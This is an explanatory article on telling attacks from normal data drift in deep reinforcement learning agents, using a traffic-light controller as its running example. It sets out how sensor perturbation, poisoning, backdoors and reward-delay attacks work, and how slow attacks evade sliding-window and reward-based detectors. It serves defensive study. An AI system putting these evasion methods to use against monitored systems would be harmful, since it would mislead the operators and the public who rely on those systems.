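# Telling attacks from normal behaviour in deep reinforcement learning when the training data keep changing

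## What is a deep reinforcement learning agent, and what counts as an attack on it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, which lets the agent handle situations too numerous to list. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, power grids, medical treatment and traffic control. In early 2017 researchers began to report that an adversary could mislead such agents, and others have since built detectors for these attacks. Most detectors look for unusual data, but an agent's data look unusual fairly often even when nobody is attacking it.

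### The agent at the junction

A deep reinforcement learning agent can, for example, control the traffic lights at a four-way junction. Detectors count the vehicles in each lane, and about every ten seconds the agent decides which directions get green. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, built such an agent in a traffic simulator. Its input is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current green has lasted. It chooses among eight pairs of compatible signal phases (a phase is the green for one movement, such as a left turn), and a fixed rule excludes any pair that would break the minimum green time or the clearance interval. The agent reduced average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned conventional controller that lengthens or shortens greens by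 hand-written rules.

The state is the actual situation at the junction. The observation is what the detectors report about it, which is always incomplete and sometimes wrong. An action is the choice of a phase pair. The reward is a number that grades each step. Kwesiga and colleagues used minus the total delay of all vehicles, while *CoordLight* (2026), a system for whole networks of junctions, uses minus the total queue length, so eight stopped cars give a reward of −8. State, action, reward and next state together make up one transition, the unit of experience from which the agent learns.

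The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Queue counts satisfy this only roughly, because cars still approaching from the previous junction are not yet in any queue. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore prefer the partially observable version of the model, in which the agent receives an observation and has to infer the state from it.

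The agent's goal is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Kwesiga and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received immediately.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, here a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods in the field, estimates the values of the best possible policy by correcting an old guess a little after every transition:

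$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and that the agent's estimate for keeping the north–south light green is −40. The agent keeps it green, and eight cars are waiting afterwards, so the reward is −8. The best estimate in the new state is −30, which makes the target −8 + 0.9 × (−30) = −35. The old estimate is 5 below the target, so it rises by a tenth of that difference, to −39.5.

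If the agent instead receives a reward of −18 and everything else stays the same, the target becomes −45 and the estimate falls to −40.5. The agent is then slightly less likely to repeat a choice that in fact worked well. The update is the same whether an intruder edited the reward or the software that adds up the queues has a bug, because the update rule has no term for the cause.

A table of such values is impractical for a real junction because eight lanes with up to 20 cars each already give about 38 billion states. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network, and trained it on video games by repeatedly reducing the squared gap between estimate and target. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) applies the same method to traffic lights. Other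 agents, including the one by Kwesiga and colleagues, adjust the policy directly and limit how much a single update can change it.

### Exploration, memory, and learning after deployment

An agent that always took the best-looking action might never discover a better one. Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best, to learn about them. The common method, called ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and kept it there, so about one choice in ten was random even late in training. An agent controlling traffic lights this way will occasionally give green to an empty road, and an engineer who saw it would suspect a fault.

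Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they draw random samples for learning. Consecutive moments at a junction are very similar, and random sampling makes the transitions in each update less alike. It also mixes data from many older versions of the policy. Mnih and colleagues stored the latest million frames and used 32 random transitions for each update. Their algorithm makes one update after each new transition, so once the buffer is full, each transition, including any falsified one, is used in about 32 updates on average before newer ones overwrite it.

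The effects of an attack depend on whether the agent still learns once it is in use. Engineers can train a policy in simulation, freeze its weights, and install it. False detector readings may mislead this frozen policy for as long as they last, but they don't change it. Other agents keep learning from live traffic. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) lists this ability among the things that distinguish reinforcement learning from methods that need a ready-made data set. A false reading distorts such an agent's decision and then also corrupts its training data. Its defenders also can't assume, as they could with a frozen agent, that any change in its behaviour must have come from its inputs, its hardware, or someone tampering with the stored weights.

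### Attacks and their innocent twins

An attack is a deliberate manipulation that makes the agent learn or act in ways its designer did not intend. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, use intent to separate security problems from ordinary safety problems. This distinction is sensible, but detectors at a junction do not record intent. Their paper classifies attacks by the part of the system they target: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the memory of past experience, or the actuators that carry out actions. The later surveys by Ilahi and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues use much the same classification, sorting attacks by state, action, reward and model.

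Timing gives the second division. A test-time attack manipulates what a trained agent observes, or the commands it sends, while it operates. Poisoning manipulates the states, rewards or actions from which an agent learns. Researchers usually also assume a perturbation budget, the largest change to an observation that the attacker can make, for instance two vehicles per lane. (Some attackers only spy on an agent in order to copy it. They leave its data alone, so a search for odd data will not find them.)

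| Where the attack acts | Effect on a trained agent in operation | Effect during learning | Innocent event with a similar trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | False queue counts lead to a bad choice of phase | False counts enter the replay buffer | Noisy, blocked or dead detector |
| Actions | The lights show a phase the policy did not choose | The agent credits or blames the wrong action | Worn actuator, delayed switch, refused request |
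| Rewards | None, if the policy is frozen | The agent learns the wrong goal | Late or missing reward, changed city objective |
| Environment | Real but staged traffic steers the policy | The agent adapts to staged conditions | New traffic pattern, rain, snow |
| Stored policy or replay buffer | Altered weights change the choices | Edited transitions distort the updates | Routine retraining, storage error |

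The last row includes the backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker hides in a policy by poisoning or tampering. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a policy with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs and does what the attacker chose only when a particular trigger appears. The corresponding failure without an attacker is a blind spot, a rare situation that training never covered and that the policy handles badly.

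The resemblance in the right-hand column can be exact. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence for traffic signals and lists the attacks it has to withstand. One adds bell-curve noise to the queue counts, which the paper notes can blend into natural sensor noise. Another sets some readings to zero, and the paper uses the same formula, the true state multiplied by a mask, for both physical damage and deliberate jamming, so no test on those readings alone could separate the two. Other attacks on the list are less like accidents, because the attacker searches within the budget for the change that most disturbs the policy's choice. The defence rebuilds a plausible traffic state after some other mechanism has flagged the readings as untrustworthy. The paper assumes that mechanism exists, and its experiments apply the repair directly to attacked data so that a detector's mistakes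 cannot affect the result.

The size of the damage doesn't reveal an attacker either. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm comes from non-malicious faults and changes that resemble attacks. They trained traffic signal controllers in one simulated environment and tested them in an altered one that stood in for the real road, using ten road networks based on five real locations. They added noise to the sensor data, shortened the stretch of road that detectors cover to as little as 10 metres, or let each lane's detector fail with a probability between 5% and 70%. They delayed the controller's commands by 20 to 60 seconds. They also imposed real-world sequencing rules, under which the hardware ignores a forbidden request and holds the current phase; some versions ruled out roughly 43% of all switches. Other tests changed how drivers follow each other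 in rain and snow, or scored the controller on emissions, safety or fairness after training it on a different objective.

All these sources of mismatch made the unmodified controllers perform worse. Delayed commands increased travel times the most, and dead detectors had the smallest typical effect of the sensing problems. So a controller whose performance collapses may just have a slow switch, and an attacker who disables a few detectors may cause a loss that nobody notices. These losses were simulated, and a real city will have its own ranking.

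A new traffic pattern can have a similar effect. When Kwesiga and colleagues trained their agent on a single pattern of trips between entries and exits, it handled similar patterns but did worse under very different ones. Training on a varied set of patterns largely fixed this, and the resulting agent beat the conventional controller even on demand very different from its training data.

### What a detector does

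A detector starts from reference data, usually a record of the system from a time when its owners believe nobody was attacking it. It gives each new step or episode an anomaly score, a number that rises as the new data look less like the reference. For the junction, the score might be the number of standard deviations by which a queue exceeds its usual length at that hour. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A miss is an attack that triggers no alarm, and a false alarm is one raised when there is no attack. The false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free cases that the detector flags. At one decision every ten seconds, a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision means about 86 false alarms a day.

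Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so researchers often report a measure that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two attacked steps have scores of 4 and 7, and four normal steps have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5. The attacked step scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but the operator of a junction cannot work out from it how many alarms to expect. In most experiments, the "anomalous" cases are whatever the experimenter inserted.

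A careful attacker keeps each single deviation small. The classic answer is the cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control and which adds up small deviations over time:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest deviation from the reference average, in standard deviations, and $k$ is an allowance for normal variation. The sum $C_t$ starts at zero and raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. Suppose $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 5, and an attacker inflates every queue count by one standard deviation. A detector that waits for a single reading above 3 has only a 2.3% chance of catching each inflated reading, so it needs about 44 readings on average. The cumulative sum grows by about 0.5 per reading and reaches its limit after about ten readings. Without an attack, both rules raise a false alarm less than once in 700 readings,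 provided the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. Queue counts at a real junction are not independent, because a long queue is usually still long ten seconds later, so false alarms would be more frequent there.

Any lasting change of one standard deviation would also set off the alarm after about ten readings, including one caused by a new supermarket near the junction.

For models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, defenders have mainly treated a shift in the data as a sign of poisoning. Behzadan and Munir argued in 2018 that this approach does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Exploration shifts the data anyway, rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, and many agents keep some randomness in their choices even after training. The data also shift as the agent improves. If the agent at the junction learns to cut the average queue from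 eight cars to six, a detector fitted to its first month will flag its second month as abnormal. Engineers who keep the old reference data will get alarms about an improvement, but if they update the reference every week, it will absorb the effects of an attack that proceeds slowly enough.

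## Why do an agent's data keep changing when nobody is attacking it?

The junction agent's second month of data looked abnormal only because the agent had learned to keep the queues shorter. An agent's choices help determine which situations it meets next, so any change in the agent also changes its data.

### The visitation distribution

The visitation distribution gives the frequency of each state and action under a given policy. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How does Your RL Agent Explore?*, define it with the same discount factor as the return, so early steps count for more:

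$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s,\; a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) writes the same quantity as a product, $d^{\pi}(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. The policy affects both factors. It sets how often the agent takes each action in a given state, and it affects how often the agent reaches that state, because earlier actions led there. If the junction agent starts to favour the north–south green, that action becomes more frequent, and so do long east–west queues, even though drivers behave as before. Under mild assumptions, as Nkhumise and colleagues note, no two policies share a visitation distribution, so every update that changes the policy also changes the data.

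The images that an X-ray classifier receives today do not depend on the labels it gave yesterday, so a shift in them is evidence that something outside the classifier has changed, such as the hospital's scanner. A reinforcement learning agent's policy, however, helps to generate its own future inputs, which *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) identifies as the main reason that detectors designed for classifiers do not transfer directly. A shift in the agent's inputs may therefore be evidence only that the agent itself has changed.

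### Policy updates

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an agent's data change during training even when its environment stays the same. An untrained policy acts more or less at random and stays near its starting states. As it improves, it reaches more distant states that are missing from the earlier data. The true value of each state also changes, because it depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the value network's training targets change too. A detector therefore has no stable baseline whether it watches the agent's inputs or its value estimates.

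Much of the change in a policy does not improve it. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared copies of a deep Q-network one update apart on a set of Atari games, and found that the highest-valued action differed in roughly 10% of states. Over the ten million or so updates in training, that is about a million switches per state. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, each update still changed the highest-valued action in about 5% of states.

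This happens because all states share the same network weights, so an update based on 32 transitions also changes the outputs for other states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) traces this effect through both the value estimates and the policy. The switching continued when Schaul and colleagues held the distribution of training data fixed. It dropped sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear function.

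Some of these switches may be harmless, because two actions can have nearly equal values, but they do affect the data. Agents trained with the random exploration rate, ε, set to zero still did well in many of the games, and performance often collapsed only when the researchers also made the agent act from an older, rarely updated copy of its network. So an engineer can't remove the effect of exploration from the data just by knowing ε.

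Nkhumise and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far visitation distributions move over whole training runs. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. They added up the distances between successive policies and divided the sum by the direct distance from the first policy to the last. A ratio of 1 would mean the agent went straight to its final behaviour.

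| Task | Algorithm | Path length ÷ direct distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid, frequent rewards | Deep Q-network | 12 |
| 5×5 grid, rare rewards | Deep Q-network | 137 |
| 5×5 grid, random transitions | Deep Q-network | 458 |
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | Soft actor-critic | 1,619 |
| Mountain Car | Deep deterministic policy gradient | 1,881 |

On Mountain Car, only about half of the movement brought the agent closer to its final policy. The largest ratios are rough because they come from more than 20,000 updates, each distance is estimated from sampled data, and the bound on the total error grows with the number of updates. Even so, the path is long on a grid of 25 squares.

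*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) computed the exact shift between successive training distributions and found very little correlation with the agent's returns, so a large shift isn't a sign of poor learning. It also found that replay buffers greatly reduced the shift. A detector that monitors the buffer therefore gets a steadier signal than one that monitors fresh data, but the older transitions in the buffer also dilute any transitions an attacker has tampered with.

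### Falling exploration

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a falling exploration rate alone can cause false positives in a statistical test of whether one agent's actions influence another's. The test is designed to wrongly flag about 5% of unconnected pairs. They applied it to pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. While the exploration rate fell from 1.00 to 0.14, the test flagged 99.5% of the pairs. Once the exploration rate was constant, it flagged 3.05%, and 11.8% in a second game.

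The test fails because both agents act randomly at first and settle down later. One agent's actions therefore indicate the stage of training, which helps predict the other agent's actions. To judge whether a link is real, the test compares each pair with copies in which one agent's actions are shuffled. Shuffling removes the information about the training stage, so every original pair looks linked by comparison. When the researchers shuffled actions only within short blocks of training time, the copies kept the trend and the error rates fell to 5.25% and 5.50%. The test is designed to detect influence, not attacks, but the fix suggests that data should generally be compared with other data from the same stage of training.

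### Causes that outlast training

Data also change within a single episode. A simulated lander produces different readings high above the ground than at touchdown, and a junction at 7 a.m. differs from the same junction at 9. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a healthy agent's anomaly scores drift for this reason.

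Other learning agents also change an agent's data. If the agent at the next junction changes its green-light timing, cars arrive in different bunches, which looks like new traffic to the first agent. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) derives a bound on how much policy changes in one group of agents can disturb the objectives of the rest. The bound contains the sum of the individual changes, so many small changes can add up to a large disturbance. In experiments by Papadopoulos and Psannis, after exploration had settled, 95.7% of the action series passed stability tests in a game with one learner, compared with only 43.7% in the same game with four.

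Finally, the environment itself may change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such changes by the component that produces them: the starting states, the way observations arise from states, the mechanism that carries out the policy's choices, the transitions, or the rewards. Ordinary policy improvement shifts the visitation distribution but leaves all five components unchanged. Both attacks and accidents can change any of the five. Wibowo and colleagues consider it an open problem to identify which component has changed from the data alone.

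Theorists use a variation budget to measure the total change in an environment. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the largest difference in rewards or transition probabilities between one episode and the next, summed over all episodes. A learning agent's data can change a lot even when this budget is zero.

Repeated changes can also reduce the agent's ability to learn, which researchers call plasticity loss. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), an agent trained with a standard algorithm cycled 20 times through four miniature Atari games and gradually lost the ability to learn them. *AltNet* (2025) notes that an agent's own changing data put similar strain on its learning even when the task stays the same. An engineer who saw only the low returns might reasonably suspect poisoning.

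Freezing the policy removes some of these causes:

| Cause | What changes | After the policy is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | Actions, and the states they lead to | Stops |
| Falling exploration rate | Share of random actions | Stops; a constant rate leaves randomness but no trend |
| Phase of the episode | Typical readings at each step | Continues, but repeats from episode to episode |
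| Other learning agents | How the surroundings respond | Continues for as long as they learn |
| Changing environment | Any of the five components | Continues |

### An example with two routes

Suppose an agent begins each episode by choosing route A or route B, and it prefers A. Early in training, 40% of its choices are exploratory, split evenly between the routes, so B appears in 20% of episodes. Later, only 4% of its choices are exploratory, so B appears in 2% of episodes. An attacker then interferes, and B appears in 4% of episodes.

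The KL divergence gives the average evidence per episode that the data come from a new distribution and not from the reference. If B has probability $p$ in the new data and $q$ in the reference, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The unit is the nat, which belongs to the natural logarithm. For the two changes,

$$D(0.02 \,\|\, 0.20) \approx 0.153 \qquad\qquad D(0.04 \,\|\, 0.02) \approx 0.008$$

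Ordinary learning shifts the data about 19 times as much as the attack does, so a detector that measures only the size of the shift will rank ordinary learning as far more suspicious than the attack.

Evidence of 100 to 1 means that the data are 100 times more likely under the new distribution than under the reference, which corresponds to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. The benign shift produces that much evidence in about 30 episodes. The attack takes about 580 episodes on average, measured against a fixed baseline of 2%. Over those 580 episodes, the agent takes route B about 23 times instead of the 12 expected at the baseline rate.

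An operator could accept 580 episodes if the baseline stayed at 2%, but it changes during training. When exploration stood at 8%, the healthy agent also took B in 4% of episodes, so this measure can't distinguish the attacked agent from the healthy agent slightly earlier in training. Engineers usually know the exploration schedule and can correct for it. They can also use the direction of the change, because falling exploration makes B rarer while the attack makes it more common. But policy updates follow no schedule. If the agent learns that B is faster on market days, the share of B will rise from 2% to 4% without an attack.

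### Three choices of reference

The simplest reference is a fixed sample of past data. It suits a frozen policy in stable surroundings, where comparing new data with the sample would reveal the route attack after about 580 episodes. If the agent is still learning, the sample goes out of date, as it did at the junction.

A sliding window keeps only the latest data, so the reference moves with the agent. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) observes that detectors in changing environments need regular retraining of this kind, and it analyses how much effort an attacker needs to mislead them. In the version that *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes, the detector treats the average of the last $n$ points as the centre of normal behaviour. Each new point $x$ replaces an old one and moves the centre:

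$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}\,(x - x_{\text{old}})$$

The formula makes no distinction between honest points and an attacker's.

For the route agent, take a window of 200 episodes and an attack that begins when the share of B is steady at 2%. As attacked episodes replace clean ones, the share of B in the window climbs towards 4%, and each new episode looks less unusual than the one before. The evidence adds up to about 0.47 nats, or odds of 1.6 to 1. After 200 episodes the window contains only attacked data and no further evidence arrives. A patient attacker who raised the share in small steps would leave even less. (This calculation ignores chance, which makes matters worse: a share of 2% in 200 episodes is four trips, give or take two.)

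Total evidence grows in proportion to the window's length, so reaching 100 to 1 takes about 2,000 episodes. A window that long includes a lot of outdated behaviour. Suppose the share of B falls steadily from 20% to 2% over 10,000 episodes. When it reaches 2%, the average over the last 2,000 episodes is 3.8%. Against that average, the healthy agent's 2% gives about 0.005 nats per episode, while an attacked agent's 4% gives about 0.00005. The detector would score the healthy agent as about a hundred times more unusual than the attacked one.

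The third choice is to condition on state and action, that is, to judge the next state in the light of the present state and the action just taken. The probability of a transition is a product of three factors:

$$\Pr(s, a, s') = d^{\pi}(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The policy appears only in the first two. The third describes how the environment responds to an action, which doesn't depend on why the agent took it. A trip on route B takes the same time whether the agent chose B at random or deliberately. A detector that checks only whether trips on B take their usual time will therefore not react when B falls from 20% to 2% of episodes.

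It will not react to the attack either, because the attacker in the example changes how often the agent takes B, while the trips themselves are normal. Mittag and colleagues point out that transition models cannot detect an agent that has moved into unfamiliar states where every step remains predictable. Conditioning is more useful against attacks that make the response look wrong, such as false queue counts that do not follow from the previous counts and the last green.

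Separating changes in the agent's policy from changes in the environment's response also requires knowing the full state, which queue counts do not give. Two policies may produce the same counts but leave different numbers of cars just beyond the detectors. The next counts will then differ even though the recorded state and action were the same. Other learning agents cause a similar problem because they are part of the environment, so its response changes as they learn.

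In practice nobody knows $P$ exactly, so engineers train a transition model to predict the next state, and several of the detectors for trained agents rely on one. The model's errors do depend on the policy. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy, and tested the model on the new behaviour without retraining it. The error grew with the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

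For example, if the route agent takes B in 20% of a thousand episodes, it makes 200 trips on B, but at 2% it makes only 20. An average travel time from 20 trips is about three times as uncertain as one from 200. If the agent suddenly starts taking B more often, for whatever reason, the prediction errors will rise even though B hasn't changed. Errors also compound when a model predicts several steps ahead from its own output, as *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) explains.

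Retraining on everything the agent has ever done doesn't solve the problem. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that learned to walk, hop and run. When the states and actions from different points in training were plotted, they barely overlapped. Such two-dimensional plots can exaggerate gaps, but the prediction errors were consistent with them. A transition model trained on all past data was fairly accurate on average across the old policies but less accurate on the current one, and training it to convergence made little difference. Wang and colleagues got better results by giving more weight to data from policies similar to the current one. Those are mostly recent policies, so a detector that used the same weighting would again be vulnerable to a slow attack.

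## How do delayed rewards hold up the discovery of an attack?

An operator who can't tell from an agent's inputs whether the agent is under attack could watch for a fall in its rewards instead. But rewards can come late, and returns vary a lot between episodes.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is the problem of working out which actions led to an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for a delay. Sometimes an early action leads to a reward only if others follow, as when an agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. In other cases the early action settles the outcome, which becomes visible only later. The agent then has to ignore everything it did in between when assigning credit. Most methods handle this badly because they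 give the most credit to the latest actions.

In Q-learning, a delayed reward can take many episodes to affect the values of earlier actions. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, all values start at zero, and only the last step brings a reward. If the agent repeats the same actions and updates once after each step, the first episode changes only the value of the last action. The second episode also changes the value of the action before it, and the value of the first action doesn't change until the 20th episode. Sampling at random from a replay buffer usually speeds this up, but the values change in a similar order.

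Suppose an attacker hides the cars on a side road at the junction for a few minutes around 8:00. The agent gives that road too little green, and by 8:10 its queue has reached back into the previous junction. About 60 decisions separate the false readings from the worst of the congestion. An engineer who looks at the log for 8:10 will find accurate readings and sensible choices. The engineer could rerun the morning in a simulator with one choice changed and compare the results, but the rerun would start from the recorded counts, which are false.

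### How long a fall in return takes to show

Suppose each day at the junction is one episode. Total delay averages 500 vehicle-hours a day, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 100, and an attack adds $\delta$ vehicle-hours a day. The operator compares the average over $n$ days with the old average and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of noticing the attack, the operator needs about

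$$n \approx (1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 6.2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

days. The two numbers in brackets come from the bell curve, one for the false-alarm rate and one for the chance of detection.

| Extra delay per day (vehicle-hours) | Days needed | Total extra delay by then (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 25 | 99 | 2,475 |
| 12.5 | 396 | 4,950 |

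An attack that does half as much harm each day takes four times as long to detect, so it does twice as much total damage before the operator is likely to notice it.

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the days are independent, the old average is known exactly, and the operator tests once, on exactly the right days. An operator who tests every evening has more chances of a false alarm and so needs a stricter threshold, which lengthens the wait.

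If the agent is still learning, it also trains on data from the attack until someone discovers it. At one decision every ten seconds, it records about 855,000 transitions in 99 days. A replay buffer of a million transitions, the size Mnih and colleagues used, would by then consist mostly of data from the attack. Engineers might also have copied the policy to other junctions, or used data from those three months as the reference for a new detector.

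Better statistics can shorten the wait considerably. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) use the rewards within each episode instead of their total. Their basic test weights each time step according to how much the rewards normally vary and how they are correlated, so noisy steps count for less.

For example, suppose an episode has two independent rewards, an early one with a standard deviation of 1 and a late one with a standard deviation of 10, and an attack lowers both by 1. The sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so by the formula above the operator needs about 156 episodes. If the operator weights each reward by the inverse of its variance, about six episodes are enough.

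Greenberg and Mannor trained agents on three simulated control tasks, froze them, and then changed the environment. They set every test to a 5% chance of a false alarm per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. When the task was to balance a pendulum, the test on the average reward did not detect even a tripling of the penalty for using force. Their new tests detected it in every run, usually within a few episodes. In some cases the standard tests did worse with ten full episodes than with the first tenth of one, because the later rewards were so noisy.

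The weighting can also mislead. Lengthening the pendulum lowered some rewards but slightly raised the heavily weighted ones, so the basic weighted test failed. Running one of the new tests alongside two standard ones solved this but slightly reduced sensitivity. However, the method needs a frozen policy and a reward that the operator can see and trust.

### Missing and misleading rewards

Many deployed agents no longer receive a reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) lists some reasons: the person who gave the rewards is absent, a sensor has failed, or the reward is inaccessible once the agent is in use. A reward may also be sparse, or zero at almost every step. In medicine, for example, the only reward may be whether the patient survives. A sparse reward need not be late, but the operator still has few nonzero rewards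 to compare.

Where rewards continue, they can give early warning of an attack. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. If the acceptance rate fell from 30% to 29%, about 13,000 suggestions would be enough to detect the drop, which would take about a minute even if only one request in twenty produced a suggestion. But Cursor Tab's developers update the model about every two hours, and any update may change the acceptance rate without an attack. Behdin and colleagues argue that agents which still receive rewards should never stop learning. An operator who followed this advice would not have the frozen policy that Greenberg and Mannor's test needs.

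The reward may also come from the sensors that are under attack. If the junction agent's reward is minus the queue length, an attacker who hides five of eight waiting cars from the detectors raises the reward from −8 to −3. An operator who watched only the reward would think the agent had improved. Travel times from a separate source, such as navigation apps, would help reveal the attack, although they arrive later.

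### Authentic rewards at the wrong time

An attacker can do a lot of harm without changing the value of any reward. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls the scheduler, the software that decides when each computing task runs. The attacker can read the agent's memory and can delay a reward by up to eight steps or drop it, but can't alter rewards as other poisoning attacks do.

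Suppose the junction agent alternates between two choices, the first always earning −2 and the second −8. If every reward arrives one step late, the agent credits the first choice with −8 and the second with −2. It learns that the worse choice is better, yet the list of rewards has barely changed. A detector that checks the average reward, or how often each value occurs, would find nothing unusual until the agent began to act on what it had learned.

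Sarkar and colleagues tested deep Q-learning agents on two Atari games, Pong and Breakout, under two threat models. In the first, the attacker could deliver the stored rewards in any order or drop them. In the second, secure time stamps let the learner reject any reward that arrived out of order, so the attacker could only drop rewards or shift them later.

Some attacks were meant only to ruin the agent's performance. Under the first threat model, they left the agent scoring close to −21 in Pong, the worst possible result, and close to zero in Breakout. Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps made little difference. Trained agents also collapsed when they continued to learn from delayed rewards, which matters for any agent that keeps learning after deployment.

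Other attacks were meant to make the agent stand still when a normally trained agent would move. This was harder, but the attacks succeeded much more often than random or fixed delays did.

The time stamps stopped the reordering but did not protect the agent, which still scored about −20 in Pong and stayed far below normal in Breakout. The targeted attack also still worked better than random shifting. The stamps failed because the learner used them only to check the order of the rewards. If steps 5, 6, 7 and 8 receive the rewards from steps 1, 3, 4 and 6, the stamps are in order, so the rewards pass the check even though those from steps 2 and 5 are missing and the other four are assigned to the wrong steps.

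A stricter learner would accept a reward only if its stamp matched that of the transition. This should expose the shift if the sensor stamps each reading as it takes it and the attacker can't forge the stamp. Sarkar and colleagues did not test such a rule. They expect that keeping states and rewards synchronised will often require hardware support, and they leave open whether learning methods could work with less exact timing.

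### Would ordinary network lag look the same?

Delays are normal in most systems that change over time, according to the dissertation *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Random delays can make observations arrive out of order or several at once, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes. Rewards sent over the same kind of network could arrive this way too, so a few late or jumbled rewards are weak evidence of an attack.

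The damage also doesn't show whether an attack or a fault delayed the rewards. Sarkar and colleagues compared their attack with two crude ones, a fixed delay of eight steps and a random choice among the stored rewards. Both resemble faults more than strategy, yet under the first threat model they ruined the agent about as thoroughly as the optimised attack. A badly configured network could presumably do the same if the software assigns each reward to whichever step is current when it arrives. If the software waits and matches each reward to its own step, the delay only postpones learning. The agent still has to act in the meantime, and *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020) treats late policy updates and exploration without feedback as the main difficulties.

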